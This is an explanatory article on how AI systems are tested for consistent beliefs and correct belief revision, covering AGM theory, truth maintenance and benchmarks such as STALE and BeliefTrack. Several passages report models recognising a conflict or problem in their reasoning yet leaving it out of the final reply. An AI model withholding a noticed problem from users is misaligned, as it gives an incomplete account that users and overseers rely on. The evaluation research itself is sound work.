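# Testing whether AI systems keep consistent beliefs and revise the conclusions that depend on them

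## What these tests ask and how one is built

Belief revision means taking in new information that contradicts earlier beliefs, giving up the beliefs that no longer fit, and keeping the rest. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have begun to test it in AI systems that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. The tests check whether a system notices that new information contradicts older information, tells the user, explains the conflict, and corrects the conclusions that depended on the older information while leaving the others alone.

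Suppose an AI assistant is helping a household replace its boiler. In a first conversation, the assistant learns that the supplier will dispatch the new boiler on 3 March and that delivery takes five days. It concludes that the boiler will arrive on 8 March and books the installer for 9 March. The old boiler must be off that day, both because the installer needs it off and because a gas inspector is coming. The price is within the household's budget. In a later conversation, the user mentions that delivery takes nine days.

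These statements form a small graph, with an arrow running from each premise to whatever rests on it:

| Conclusion | Arrows coming in from | After the nine-day notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The boiler arrives on 8 March | Dispatch on 3 March; five-day delivery | Changes to 12 March |
| The installer comes on 9 March | The arrival date | Must move to 13 March or later |
| The old boiler must be off on 9 March | The installer's visit; separately, the gas inspection | Stands, because of the inspection |
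| The purchase is within budget | The price; the budget | Stands |

The first three rows are dependent conclusions because their support includes the statement that has changed. An assistant that leaves the installer on 9 March makes the mistake of under-revision, which means keeping a conclusion that has lost all its support. An assistant that cancels everything planned for 9 March and tells the household to leave the old boiler running makes the opposite mistake, over-revision, because it rejects a conclusion that the inspection still supports.

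The truth maintenance systems of the late 1970s, where Almeida and Casals (2026) begin their history in *From Doyle to AGM*, recorded the justification for every belief so that when one belief changed, those that depended on it could be updated too. Nothing in a language model guarantees this update. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, point out that the model answers from a conversation that still contains both the retracted statement and its own earlier answer.

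Outdated facts can cause problems in practice. In March 2026 Amazon said that in one of several recent outages of its retail site, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company attributes the outage to user error that its systems allowed to spread, and says the cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents. Neither account establishes whether the tool had access to the newer information, so the case is better evidence that outdated facts cause problems than that the tool failed to revise its conclusions.

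### Four abilities

A test can check whether the system noticed the conflict, said so, explained it, and revised the conclusions it affected. A system can pass any one of these checks and fail the other three.

An assistant may notice a conflict only when asked about it. If a tester puts the two delivery times side by side and asks whether both can be true, the assistant may correctly answer no, but still list the installer on 9 March, without comment, when the user then requests a plan for the week. A flag is a statement to the user that two pieces of information conflict. An assistant that ends every reply with a warning about possible inconsistencies will flag the boiler conflict without having compared anything, so test makers add no-conflict controls, which are matched cases with the conflict removed. An assistant can also explain well why five days and nine days are incompatible once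 someone has pointed out the conflict, though it would never have found or mentioned it alone and it leaves its calendar unchanged. An assistant that always uses the last number it read will move the arrival to 12 March and the installer to the 13th. Those dates are right, but the assistant doesn't tell the user, who has arranged to be at home on the 9th, about the change.

*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) already scored some of these separately: recognising that a conflict exists, pinpointing it, and giving distinct answers for the conflicting sources. Later experiments show that a model can be much better at one of these abilities than another. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) added a contradictory fact to tax cases, for example that a couple files jointly when the description also has them filing separately. The four most accurate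 of their six models gave the tax bill for the original case 63–76% of the time, and declined to answer in at most 15% of cases. When asked only to check the same facts for gaps and contradictions, these four models caught 75–83% of the contradictions.

The experiment doesn't show whether the models noticed the contradiction and failed to report it. They could answer only with a dollar amount or a blank, so a model that overlooked the contradiction looks the same as one that noticed it and chose one of the conflicting facts. Checking facts is also a different task from calculating with them, so a model that finds the contradiction when checking may have missed it when calculating.

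*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) gives more direct evidence of silence in models that take images as well as text. These models often recognised a hidden problem in their written reasoning but left it out of the final response. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found a similar gap with instructions. They told five small and mid-size models to be two opposing characters at once, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, with neither taking priority. When asked directly whether the two were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. When asked an ordinary question, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race, they left it out of half their responses. Instructions are neither true nor false, so "conflict" has to cover both statements that cannot all be true and instructions that nobody can follow all at once.

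### What "belief" means here

In this literature, a belief is what a system treats as true, as shown by its answers, its stated probabilities or its actions. The term does not imply anything about inner experience. The three kinds of evidence may disagree. For example, the assistant could tell the user that the delivery will arrive on 12 March, put the chance of it arriving by the 8th at 40%, and send the installer a confirmation for the 9th.

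Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which all 16 responses depend on one hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and a higher number always makes the matching action more likely. If a language model's responses were unrelated, one number could not predict them. For the most capable models, the number estimated from one group of responses put the held-out responses in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time, where chance gives 50%. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. These models also showed framing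 effects, often requiring more certainty before acting when the prompt described the choice as a bet than when it described an equivalent choice in other words.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' decisions matched their stated probabilities by asking for each in a separate conversation, so that neither answer could influence the other. If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill reflected all the information it had, then its decision would not help an observer who already knew that probability to predict the illness. The decisions did help, so the models were acting on information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models. For tests of revision, this suggests that a direct question is a fair measure of what a strong model currently believes but a poor one for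 a weak model, and that it is worth checking what a model does as well as what it says.

It is harder to say whether anything inside the system is a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. In their view, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world, because the standard for those states is how well they help predict the text. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, so they think norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others.

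Many researchers set the matter aside and measure expressed beliefs. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: how to find a model's internal belief remains an open problem, and the expressed belief is what users see. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a further difficulty. An observer can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions, given a decent guess at what the animal wants. A model that only converses has no actions apart from its utterances, so when it asserts two contradictory things, it is unclear which one it believes. A consistency test can be scored without knowing this. If the assistant gives 8 March in one answer and 12 March in another, with no new information in between, it has failed whichever date it "really" believes.

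### Where the conflict lies

In the survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) sort conflicts by where the two sides come from. In the boiler example, both sides are in the text the system receives, five days in one conversation and nine in another. They call this inter-context conflict, and its common causes are outdated documents and misinformation. The term covers varied material. For example, *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to an agent whose memory contradicts its stored procedures.

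In a context-memory conflict, the text contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, the training data might contain the supplier's old promise of five-day delivery, while the user pastes in a notice that gives nine days. These conflicts are awkward to test because the tester must first establish what the model learned, which differs between models. Inter-context conflicts avoid this problem because the tester writes both conflicting statements.

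Finally, a model's own answers can conflict with each other, which is called intra-memory conflict. Given no documents, a model may answer "five days" to one wording of a question about the supplier and "nine days" to another. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes such cases mainly to conflicting information in the training data.

### The parts of a test

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for comparing systems) of 400 scenarios that has all the usual parts. In one scenario, the earlier information is a user's message saying that they enjoy cycling to work every day and would like advice on gear. The new information comes months later, when the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message never mentions cycling, but it rules out cycling to work for now. This is an implicit conflict, in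 which the later statement means the earlier one no longer holds, without explicitly denying it.

Each message is in its own session (a single conversation). The researchers placed unrelated conversations between and around the two sessions, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They filtered out anything that might bear on the commute, because it could cause a wrong answer for some reason other than a missed conflict.

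Then comes the probe, a question or task that reveals what the system now believes. The benchmark has three kinds, which for the boiler would look something like this:

- "Does the boiler still arrive on 8 March?"
- "Since the boiler arrives on 8 March, can you write to the installer to confirm the 9th?"
- "What do I need to do at home this week?"

The first probe is a direct question about the old belief. The second assumes the old belief is still true, and a good reply has to object to that assumption. The third is a task that mentions neither delivery time, and the system must apply the new one unprompted. The researchers gave the system each probe separately, so that the first could not help it answer the others. The kind of probe makes a large difference. On one class of conflicts, the model Qwen3.5-27B passed 76% of the direct questions and 39% of the unprompted tasks.

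Every probe needs a gold answer, the one the test's makers consider correct. Sometimes they can compute it. Park and colleagues, for example, delete the withdrawn statement from the premises and work out what follows from the rest. In other cases people have to judge, which can be difficult. Almeida and Casals give an example in which John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. Then it turns out that Massaguassú is in Brazil. At least one statement has to be given up, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Theorists have proposed principles for making such choices, which need separate discussion.

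The order of statements also matters, because a later one can be read as replacing an earlier one. Sadowski and Chudziak avoided contradictory numbers in their tax cases because a second number can look like an update or an approximation. In the boiler example the second number is meant as an update, so nine days replaces five and the gold answer is 12 March. The tax cases give two conflicting filing statuses in the same description, with nothing to show which one applies, so the right response is to decline to calculate. Test makers can also mistake compatible statements for contradictory ones. On review, Sadowski and Chudziak discarded eight such cases, including some that paired "does not file jointly" with "files separately".

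The model can receive the new information in two ways before it answers the probe. With a long context, the tester pastes the whole history into the model's input, and the model has to find the two relevant messages among everything else. With a memory system, a separate program writes notes during or after each session, stores them, and retrieves a few when a question comes in. This can fail in more ways, since the program may never write the note, may retrieve the old note but miss the new one, or may retrieve both with no sign of which is current. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, one such system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the final answer was still wrong in more than half of those cases.

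The last part of a test is the grader. If the answer is a date, a short program can compare it with the gold answer. Free-form replies have to be read, and benchmarks produce thousands of them, so researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It grades them against a rubric, the written criteria for a good answer. The judge in *STALE* receives the facts of the scenario and decides whether the reply shows awareness of the conflict and of the user's new situation. Its verdicts agreed with human ones 95.8% of the time.

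Raters agree less on vaguer questions. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two people and an LLM judge rate how evenly summaries drew on conflicting sources. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 and 0.56 between the judge and each person and 0.52 between the two people, so the judge agreed with each person about as well as another person did. A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. To reduce that risk, Lee and colleagues compared five candidate judges on 120 responses and chose one from a different model family than the models under test.

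## Which changes of belief count as correct

Test makers need a standard for correct revision before they can write a gold answer. Most theorists start from the AGM model, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as sentences and sets out postulates, which are conditions that any rational change of belief should meet.

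### The AGM postulates

The model represents someone's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything that follows from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn means "all the logical consequences of". If K contains the dispatch on 3 March and the five-day delivery time, it also contains the arrival on 8 March. Nobody reasons this thoroughly, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what someone is committed to believing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). A test can likewise treat an assistant as committed to the 8 March arrival, whether or not it has worked out the date.

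Three operations change a belief set:

- **Expansion**, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing. The assistant learns that the new boiler is white.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows. The supplier withdraws its five-day estimate without giving another.
- **Revision**, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever has to go to keep the set consistent. The supplier gives nine days as the delivery time.

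Revision combines contraction and expansion. By the Levi identity, K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". The assistant first gives up the belief that delivery doesn't take nine days, then adds the belief that it does.

There are six basic postulates for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | For the boiler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new set contains everything that follows from it | With dispatch on 3 March and nine-day delivery comes arrival on 12 March |
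| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The new set contains the new information | The assistant believes that delivery takes nine days |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The new set contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs plus the new one | On hearing that the boiler is white, the assistant doesn't conclude that its warranty is longer |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new information contradicts nothing, every old belief stays | The boiler's colour leaves the 8 March arrival alone |
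| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The new set has no contradictions unless the new information contradicts itself | The assistant doesn't believe in both five days and nine |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Wording makes no difference | "Nine days" and "a week and two days" lead to the same calendar |

Two supplementary postulates concern messages with two parts. Superexpansion is K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q, where ∧ means "and". Subexpansion is the reverse, (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q), if K ∗ p does not contain ¬q. Together they mean that if q is compatible with K ∗ p, learning p and q at once gives the same beliefs as learning p and then adding q. For example, the resulting beliefs should be the same whether the supplier mentions the nine-day delivery and the need for a signature in one email or in two.

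Inclusion and Vacuity constrain only the no-conflict controls, where the assistant should simply add the new fact. If p contradicts K, then K + p contains every sentence in the language, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Inclusion then rules out nothing, and Vacuity doesn't apply. For the nine-day notice, the basic postulates require only that the revised set be consistent and logically closed, contain the nine days, and not depend on how the supplier worded the notice.

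Many sets fit that description. The assistant could keep the arrival on 8 March and conclude that the boiler must have left the warehouse in late February. To settle such choices, Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, or how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. A law of nature would normally outrank a single fact. But as Almeida and Casals point out, the theory gives little guidance on where to get the ranking, so in practice the test maker has to supply it, for example by stating that the dispatch date comes from a tracking page.

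AGM also does not cover flags and explanations. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) notes that the theory leaves out facts that the revision itself makes true. One such fact, which the household needs to know, is that the assistant used to believe the arrival date was 8 March and no longer does.

### Keeping the beliefs that have nothing to do with the conflict

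An assistant can satisfy the AGM postulates even if it forgets all its earlier beliefs whenever someone contradicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an operator that produces the belief set Cn({p}) if p contradicts K, and K + p otherwise. After the nine-day notice, an assistant using this operator would believe that delivery takes nine days but have no opinion about the budget, the inspection or even the dispatch date, so it couldn't work out when the boiler would arrive.

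In 1999, Rohit Parikh proposed a relevance condition as a remedy. It divides the belief set into the smallest possible parts that share no basic vocabulary, and allows new information about one part to change only that part. Sentences about the price and the budget share no terms with sentences about delivery, so new information about delivery can't change the budget conclusion. The condition is compatible with AGM. However, shared vocabulary doesn't show which beliefs support which, so it can't explain why the installer's visit has to move while the old boiler still has to be off on 9 March.

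To judge whether a change of belief is correct, a test needs a record of reasons. One simple kind is a belief base, a set of sentences that someone holds independently, from which all their other beliefs follow. A derived belief is dropped automatically when the base no longer supports it. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob's belief about Ms Smith rests on his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When both men learn that the party won't back it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her to vote against. Their answers were identical before the news, so a tester who recorded only those answers couldn't tell what either should believe afterwards.

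Belief bases also avoid a problem with contraction, because contraction on a belief base doesn't have to satisfy the AGM postulate of Recovery. Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source reports that she had a child. Under Recovery, the belief in a son and a daughter comes back too, although its only source was the novel.

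### Truth maintenance, step by step

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that keeps a fuller record and works alongside a separate reasoning program. Each belief is a node with one or more justifications, and is labeled IN if the program currently believes it and OUT if not. A justification lists nodes that must be IN and sometimes nodes that must be OUT. For example, "delivery takes five days" might hold as long as the supplier's quote is IN and any corrected figure is OUT.

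At the start, all the boiler conclusions are IN. "The old boiler must be off on 9 March" has two justifications, the installer's visit and the gas inspection. The lecture slide *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* sets out what happens when a new justification arrives. Applied to the nine-day notice, the steps are:

1. The program records the supplier's notice as a justification for "delivery takes nine days", and that node becomes IN.
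2. It follows the arrows forward and lists every node that the change might affect: the five-day delivery, the arrival on 8 March, the installer's visit on 9 March, and the old boiler being off. It suspends their labels. The budget isn't on the list, so its label stays as it was.
3. For each listed node, it looks for a justification that still holds. The five-day delivery required any corrected figure to be OUT, so it goes OUT. The arrival on 8 March then loses its only justification and goes OUT, and so does the installer's visit. The old boiler's node has lost the visit but still has the inspection, so it returns to IN.
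4. It checks whether any node that stands for a contradiction is IN. If both delivery times had stayed IN, the program would trace their justifications back to the assumptions behind them and give one up.

The reasoning program, not the truth maintenance system, calculates the new arrival date. It derives 12 March from the dispatch date and the nine days, then passes the date to the truth maintenance system as a new node with its own justification.

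The support in step 3 must not be circular. Suppose the householder took 9 March off work because the installer was coming, and the assistant later noted the day off as a reason to keep the installer on the 9th. Each belief supports the other. Once the arrival date is no longer believed, neither has any other support, so the program labels both OUT.

This procedure gives a gold answer for every node, but those answers can be wrong if the graph is wrong. If the test maker leaves out the arrow from the inspection to the old boiler, the program will label that node OUT, and an assistant that sensibly keeps the boiler off will lose marks.

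### Corrections and changes in the world

So far, the nine-day notice has corrected a five-day figure that was wrong all along. New information can also show that the world has changed. Following Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, logicians call the response to a correction "revision" and the response to a change "update", though in ordinary speech either can be called an update. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) describes how the two work.

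The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. A listener who is told that there is a book on the table can rule out the magazine, but one who is told that a book has since been put there can't. Revision keeps only the possible worlds that fit the message, which here leaves the one with a book and no magazine. Update applies the change to each possible world, so the book world stays as it was and the magazine world becomes one with both.

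Update can therefore violate Vacuity, one of the AGM postulates. "There is a book on the table" does not contradict the listener's earlier beliefs, so Vacuity requires the listener to keep believing that only one item is on the table and to conclude that the magazine is not there. A test that applied Vacuity to this case would reject the correct answer.

For the boiler, the two readings can give different dates. If the supplier misquoted the delivery time, the boiler that left on 3 March arrives on 12 March. If the supplier has just switched to a slower courier for new orders, the boiler still arrives on 8 March. The user might write "delivery takes nine days" in both cases. When two statements come in sessions days or months apart, both readings are natural, so the test has to specify which one applies.

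The choice also affects questions about the past. In the cycling scenario from Chao and colleagues' benchmark, the user cycled to work before breaking a leg. The broken leg is a change, so an assistant that decides the user never cycled has wrongly treated it as a correction.

Dates remove most of the ambiguity. For Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, the important question is whether sentences keep their truth values when the world changes. "The block is on the table" can be true today and false tomorrow, but adding "at time 0" fixes its truth value. Once every sentence has a date, update comes very close to AGM revision. A test maker could write "the boiler dispatched on 3 March will take nine days" and leave no doubt about the gold answer.

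### Revising more than once

The AGM postulates put almost no limits on what happens when a second message contradicts the result of the first. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more, with which, as *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change* quotes them, "any rational system of belief change should comply". In these, ⊢ means "implies" and ⊬ "does not imply":

- **DP1.** If q ⊢ p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Learning something general and then something more specific is the same as learning the specific thing alone.
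- **DP2.** If q ⊢ ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. If the second message contradicts the first, the first leaves no trace.
- **DP3.** If K ∗ q ⊢ p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q ⊢ p. If q alone would lead to believing p, it still does so after p.
- **DP4.** If K ∗ q ⊬ ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q ⊬ ¬p. If q alone wouldn't lead to rejecting p, it doesn't do so after p.

Suppose the supplier writes a third time to say the delivery will take five days after all. Under DP2, the assistant should go back to expecting the delivery on 8 March and the installer on the 9th, as if the nine-day notice had never come. The assistant that forgets everything fails here, because after two contradictions it believes only that the delivery will take five days.

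DP2 clashes with AGM if revision depends on the belief set alone. Two people with different pasts can arrive at the same belief set, and DP2 may then require them to respond differently to the same message. Darwiche and Pearl therefore moved from belief sets to belief states, according to *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023). A belief state can also record which possibilities are more plausible than others.

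Robert Stalnaker argued that DP2 discards too much. His example uses coins in two boxes, but the same problem can arise in the boiler example. The household first expects delivery in five days, in the afternoon. The supplier then writes that delivery will take nine days and come in the morning, and later that it will take five days after all. Because the last message contradicts part of the one before, DP2 requires the household to discard that earlier message entirely and expect an afternoon delivery again, even though nobody has cast doubt on the morning slot.

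Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, reply that Stalnaker's case leaves out an essential detail, whether the reports about the two coins are independent. If one mistake could have affected both, withdrawing one report is a reason to doubt the other. They build a probabilistic model with independent reports, and it gives the answer Stalnaker wanted. A test maker can avoid the dispute by putting one fact in each message, or by saying where each fact came from.

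The four postulates are also too weak. Darwiche and Pearl imagined an observer who meets a strange animal that looks like a bird, sees on closer inspection that it is red, and then learns from an expert that it is a mammal. Under a revision rule by Craig Boutilier, the observer stops believing that the animal is red. Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision* that this rule satisfies all four postulates. A benchmark that checked only the postulates would miss the mistake.

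### Should new information always win?

Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates. It requires the assistant to believe the nine-day figure whether it comes from the supplier, a neighbour who waited that long last month, or an anonymous comment online. Credibility-limited revision drops this requirement. The assistant revises by p if p belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged.

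Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, study a version with an intermediate option. If p is highly credible, the result is ordinary revision, K ∗ p. If p is less credible, the result is (K ∗ p) ∩ K, the beliefs held both before and after ordinary revision, which gives up whatever contradicts p without accepting p. Otherwise, K stays the same. So the assistant moves the arrival to 12 March after the supplier's notice but keeps it on 8 March after the online comment. After hearing from the neighbour, it no longer counts on 8 March but doesn't yet believe the date is 12 March, and it would do well to ask the supplier before confirming the installer.

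Sometimes only part of a message is acceptable. In Aravanis and Koutras's example, someone tells a robot to move a cup to a table and fill it. If the cup is broken, the robot can move it but not fill it. For each possible starting situation, their method replaces the message with a weaker one that could come true there.

Friedman and Halpern argue that the postulates shouldn't be judged until it is clear what receiving information means. If "learning p" means the agent has already accepted p, Success is trivially true, and the hard question is when to accept p. They imagine a scientist who believes heavy objects fall faster, drops a heavy book and a light one from the Tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. She probably won't give up her theory after a single trial.

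They describe two possible settings. In one, every observation is certain, as evidence is in Bayes' rule. Success then holds, but no two observations can contradict each other, so "five days" and "nine days" can't both be observations. One way to resolve this is to treat the messages themselves as the observations. The assistant can then be certain that the supplier wrote "five" and later "nine", but it has to infer the delivery time. In the other setting, the assistant weighs the strength of new information against its old beliefs and may reject the new information.

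They also criticize another postulate that many theorists regarded as beyond dispute, that learning something already believed changes nothing. Suppose the assistant believes weakly in the 3 March dispatch and firmly in the five-day delivery, and then learns that the boiler won't arrive on the 8th. It should give up the dispatch date, but if the supplier had confirmed that date beforehand, it should give up the delivery time instead. The confirmation changes no answer when it arrives, but it changes the gold answer later, so test makers can't treat repeated facts as harmless padding.

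### Testing language models against the postulates

*AGM-Bench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests language models against the theory. Its 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios vary in logical complexity and cover six postulates for single revisions and Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated ones. All seven models tested usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency), but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation (the benchmark's name for leaving unrelated beliefs alone).

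The benchmark replaces Closure, one of the usual six postulates, with Preservation, which isn't an AGM postulate and is closer to Parikh's relevance condition. The assistant that forgets everything would fail Preservation while satisfying AGM. The benchmark also describes Inclusion as minimal change, which suggests a limit on how much a model may give up, but the formal postulate limits only what a model may add. The two violations are therefore better evidence that models change the wrong beliefs than that they break AGM's rules.

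Under repeated revision, the models held on to information that later messages had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. This pattern may not hold for current models, because the two reasoning models that the benchmark names, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, several generations ago.

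## Closed worlds in which the right belief can be computed

The AGM postulates often allow several outcomes, and the test maker has to choose one. Some researchers avoid this choice by building a closed world, an artificial setting with a complete list of the hypotheses that could be true and an exact statement of what each one predicts. A program removes every hypothesis that the evidence rules out. After each new piece of evidence, the tester asks the model which hypotheses are left and compares its answer with the program's.

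In the boiler example, the hypotheses could be all the arrival dates from 4 to 14 March. If the boiler is dispatched on 3 March and delivery takes five days, the only possible date is 8 March. When the delivery time is changed to nine days, the only possible date becomes 12 March.

Making the comparison at every turn matters. In a robotics test, *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), accuracy in three of the conditions fell to 20–25% at the third step, when most sequences introduce the report that tests the belief, then recovered to 62–81% at the fourth. Scoring only the last step would have counted most of these runs as successes.

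### BeliefTrack

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method in BeliefTrack, a benchmark with two tasks. The first, Rule Discovery, adapts a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason in which people try to find a hidden rule about triples of numbers. *WILT*, an earlier test for language models by Banatt, Cheng and Hwu, is also based on Wason's puzzle, but it requires the model to gather evidence over several turns, whereas BeliefTrack supplies the evidence. Each turn, the model is given one or more triples marked YES or NO, depending on whether they fit the hidden rule, and lists the candidate rules that are still possible. The published prompt has ten candidates, from simple ones such as "the numbers are in ascending order" to complicated ones such as "either exactly one number is negative or the numbers are ascending, but not both".

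The second task, Circuit Diagnosis, describes an electrical circuit with exactly one fault. One of the circuits has a battery, a switch and four resistors. The prompt lists eleven possible faults, with a table of what each instrument would read under each one. Each turn gives new readings.

In both tasks a symbolic verifier, a program that applies explicit rules and involves no language model, works out the right answer. Xu and colleagues call this answer the oracle belief state. If B is the list of candidates and Eₜ is the evidence in force at turn t, then

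S*ₜ = {h ∈ B : h is consistent with every item in Eₜ}.

A correction replaces one item in Eₜ with another. The verifier then rechecks all of B, including the candidates it had ruled out.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three candidate rules: the numbers are in ascending order, their sum is greater than 10, or their product is positive.

| Turn | Evidence | Ascending predicts | Sum predicts | Product predicts | Rules left |
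| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (−1, 5, 8): YES | YES | YES | NO | Ascending, sum |
| 2 | (1, 2, 3): NO | YES | NO | YES | Sum |
| 3 | (5, 3, −1): NO | NO | NO | NO | Sum |
| 4 | Correction to turn 2: (1, 2, 3) is YES | YES | NO | YES | Ascending |

Turn 3 excludes nothing, because all three rules predict the triple's label. At turn 4 the sum rule no longer fits. The ascending rule becomes possible again, since the old label at turn 2 was the only evidence against it. The product rule now fits turn 2 as well, but turn 1 still rules it out.

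Flipping a label always replaces the entire answer, because every rule that survived turn 2 agreed with the old label and therefore contradicts the new one. The model must still keep the rest of the evidence. In Circuit Diagnosis, a correction can swap one instrument's reading for another's, so the old and new answers may overlap.

There are two ways to score the model's set, Ŝ, against the oracle's. Exact match gives 1 if the sets are identical and 0 otherwise. Jaccard overlap divides the number of hypotheses in both sets by the number in at least one, |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |Ŝ ∪ S*|. Some possible answers at turn 4 would score as follows:

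| Answer | Likely mistake | Exact match | Jaccard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Ignoring the correction | 0 | 0 |
| Ascending, sum | Restoring one rule without removing the other | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ascending, product | Forgetting turn 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| All three | Starting again from nothing | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ascending | None | 1 | 1 |

Jaccard gives partial credit, but it can't distinguish the second answer, which keeps too much, from the third, which gives up too much. BeliefTrack uses exact match to measure failures and Jaccard only as a reward in training.

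### Three failures and a strict rule

BeliefTrack reports three failure rates, each from its own set of test cases:

- **Failed Stay.** The evidence narrows the oracle set to its final size, and later turns add only evidence that changes nothing, like turn 3 above. The model fails if its answer on those later turns differs from the oracle's.
- **Failed Update.** A correction changes the oracle set, as at turn 4. The model fails if its answer at that turn differs from the new set.
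- **Failed Isolation.** Two versions of a case have the same evidence, but one adds irrelevant comments. The model fails if it is right without the comments and wrong with them.

The scores measure less than their names suggest. A model also gets a Failed Stay if it gives a wrong answer at the first turn and never changes it.

Xu and colleagues run each case three times and count it as failed if any of the three runs fails. This can make the rates much higher than an average over runs. A model with a 20% chance of failing a case in a single run has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of failing it under this rule. Qwen3.5-9B's 47% Failed Stay rate in Rule Discovery could reflect an average single-run failure rate anywhere from 19% (if all cases are equally hard) to 47% (if the same cases fail every time). The rule makes sense for someone who needs a system to be right every time, but the results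 aren't comparable with those of benchmarks that average over runs.

### What BeliefTrack found

The main experiments used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Only the second reasons at length before it answers. The table gives the percentage of failed cases:

| Model | Rules: Stay | Rules: Update | Rules: Isolation | Circuits: Stay | Circuits: Update | Circuits: Isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
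| Qwen2.5-7B, unaided | 99 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| with extra instructions | 79 | 80 | 95 | 48 | 88 | 92 |
| trained on rules | 0 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 28 | 35 |
| trained on circuits | 42 | 74 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, unaided | 47 | 60 | 84 | 43 | 63 | 95 |
| with extra instructions | 49 | 69 | 81 | 47 | 63 | 81 |
| trained on rules | 6 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 35 |
| trained on circuits | 31 | 34 | 42 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

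Qwen2.5-7B fails almost everything, so its unaided scores are weak evidence about its ability to revise. The published prompt for Rule Discovery forbids any text outside the list of rules, so a model with no separate reasoning phase has to check ten rules against all the evidence without writing out any steps. Qwen3.5-9B's Update rates are 13 and 20 points above its Stay rates, so many of its failures occur even when there is nothing to revise.

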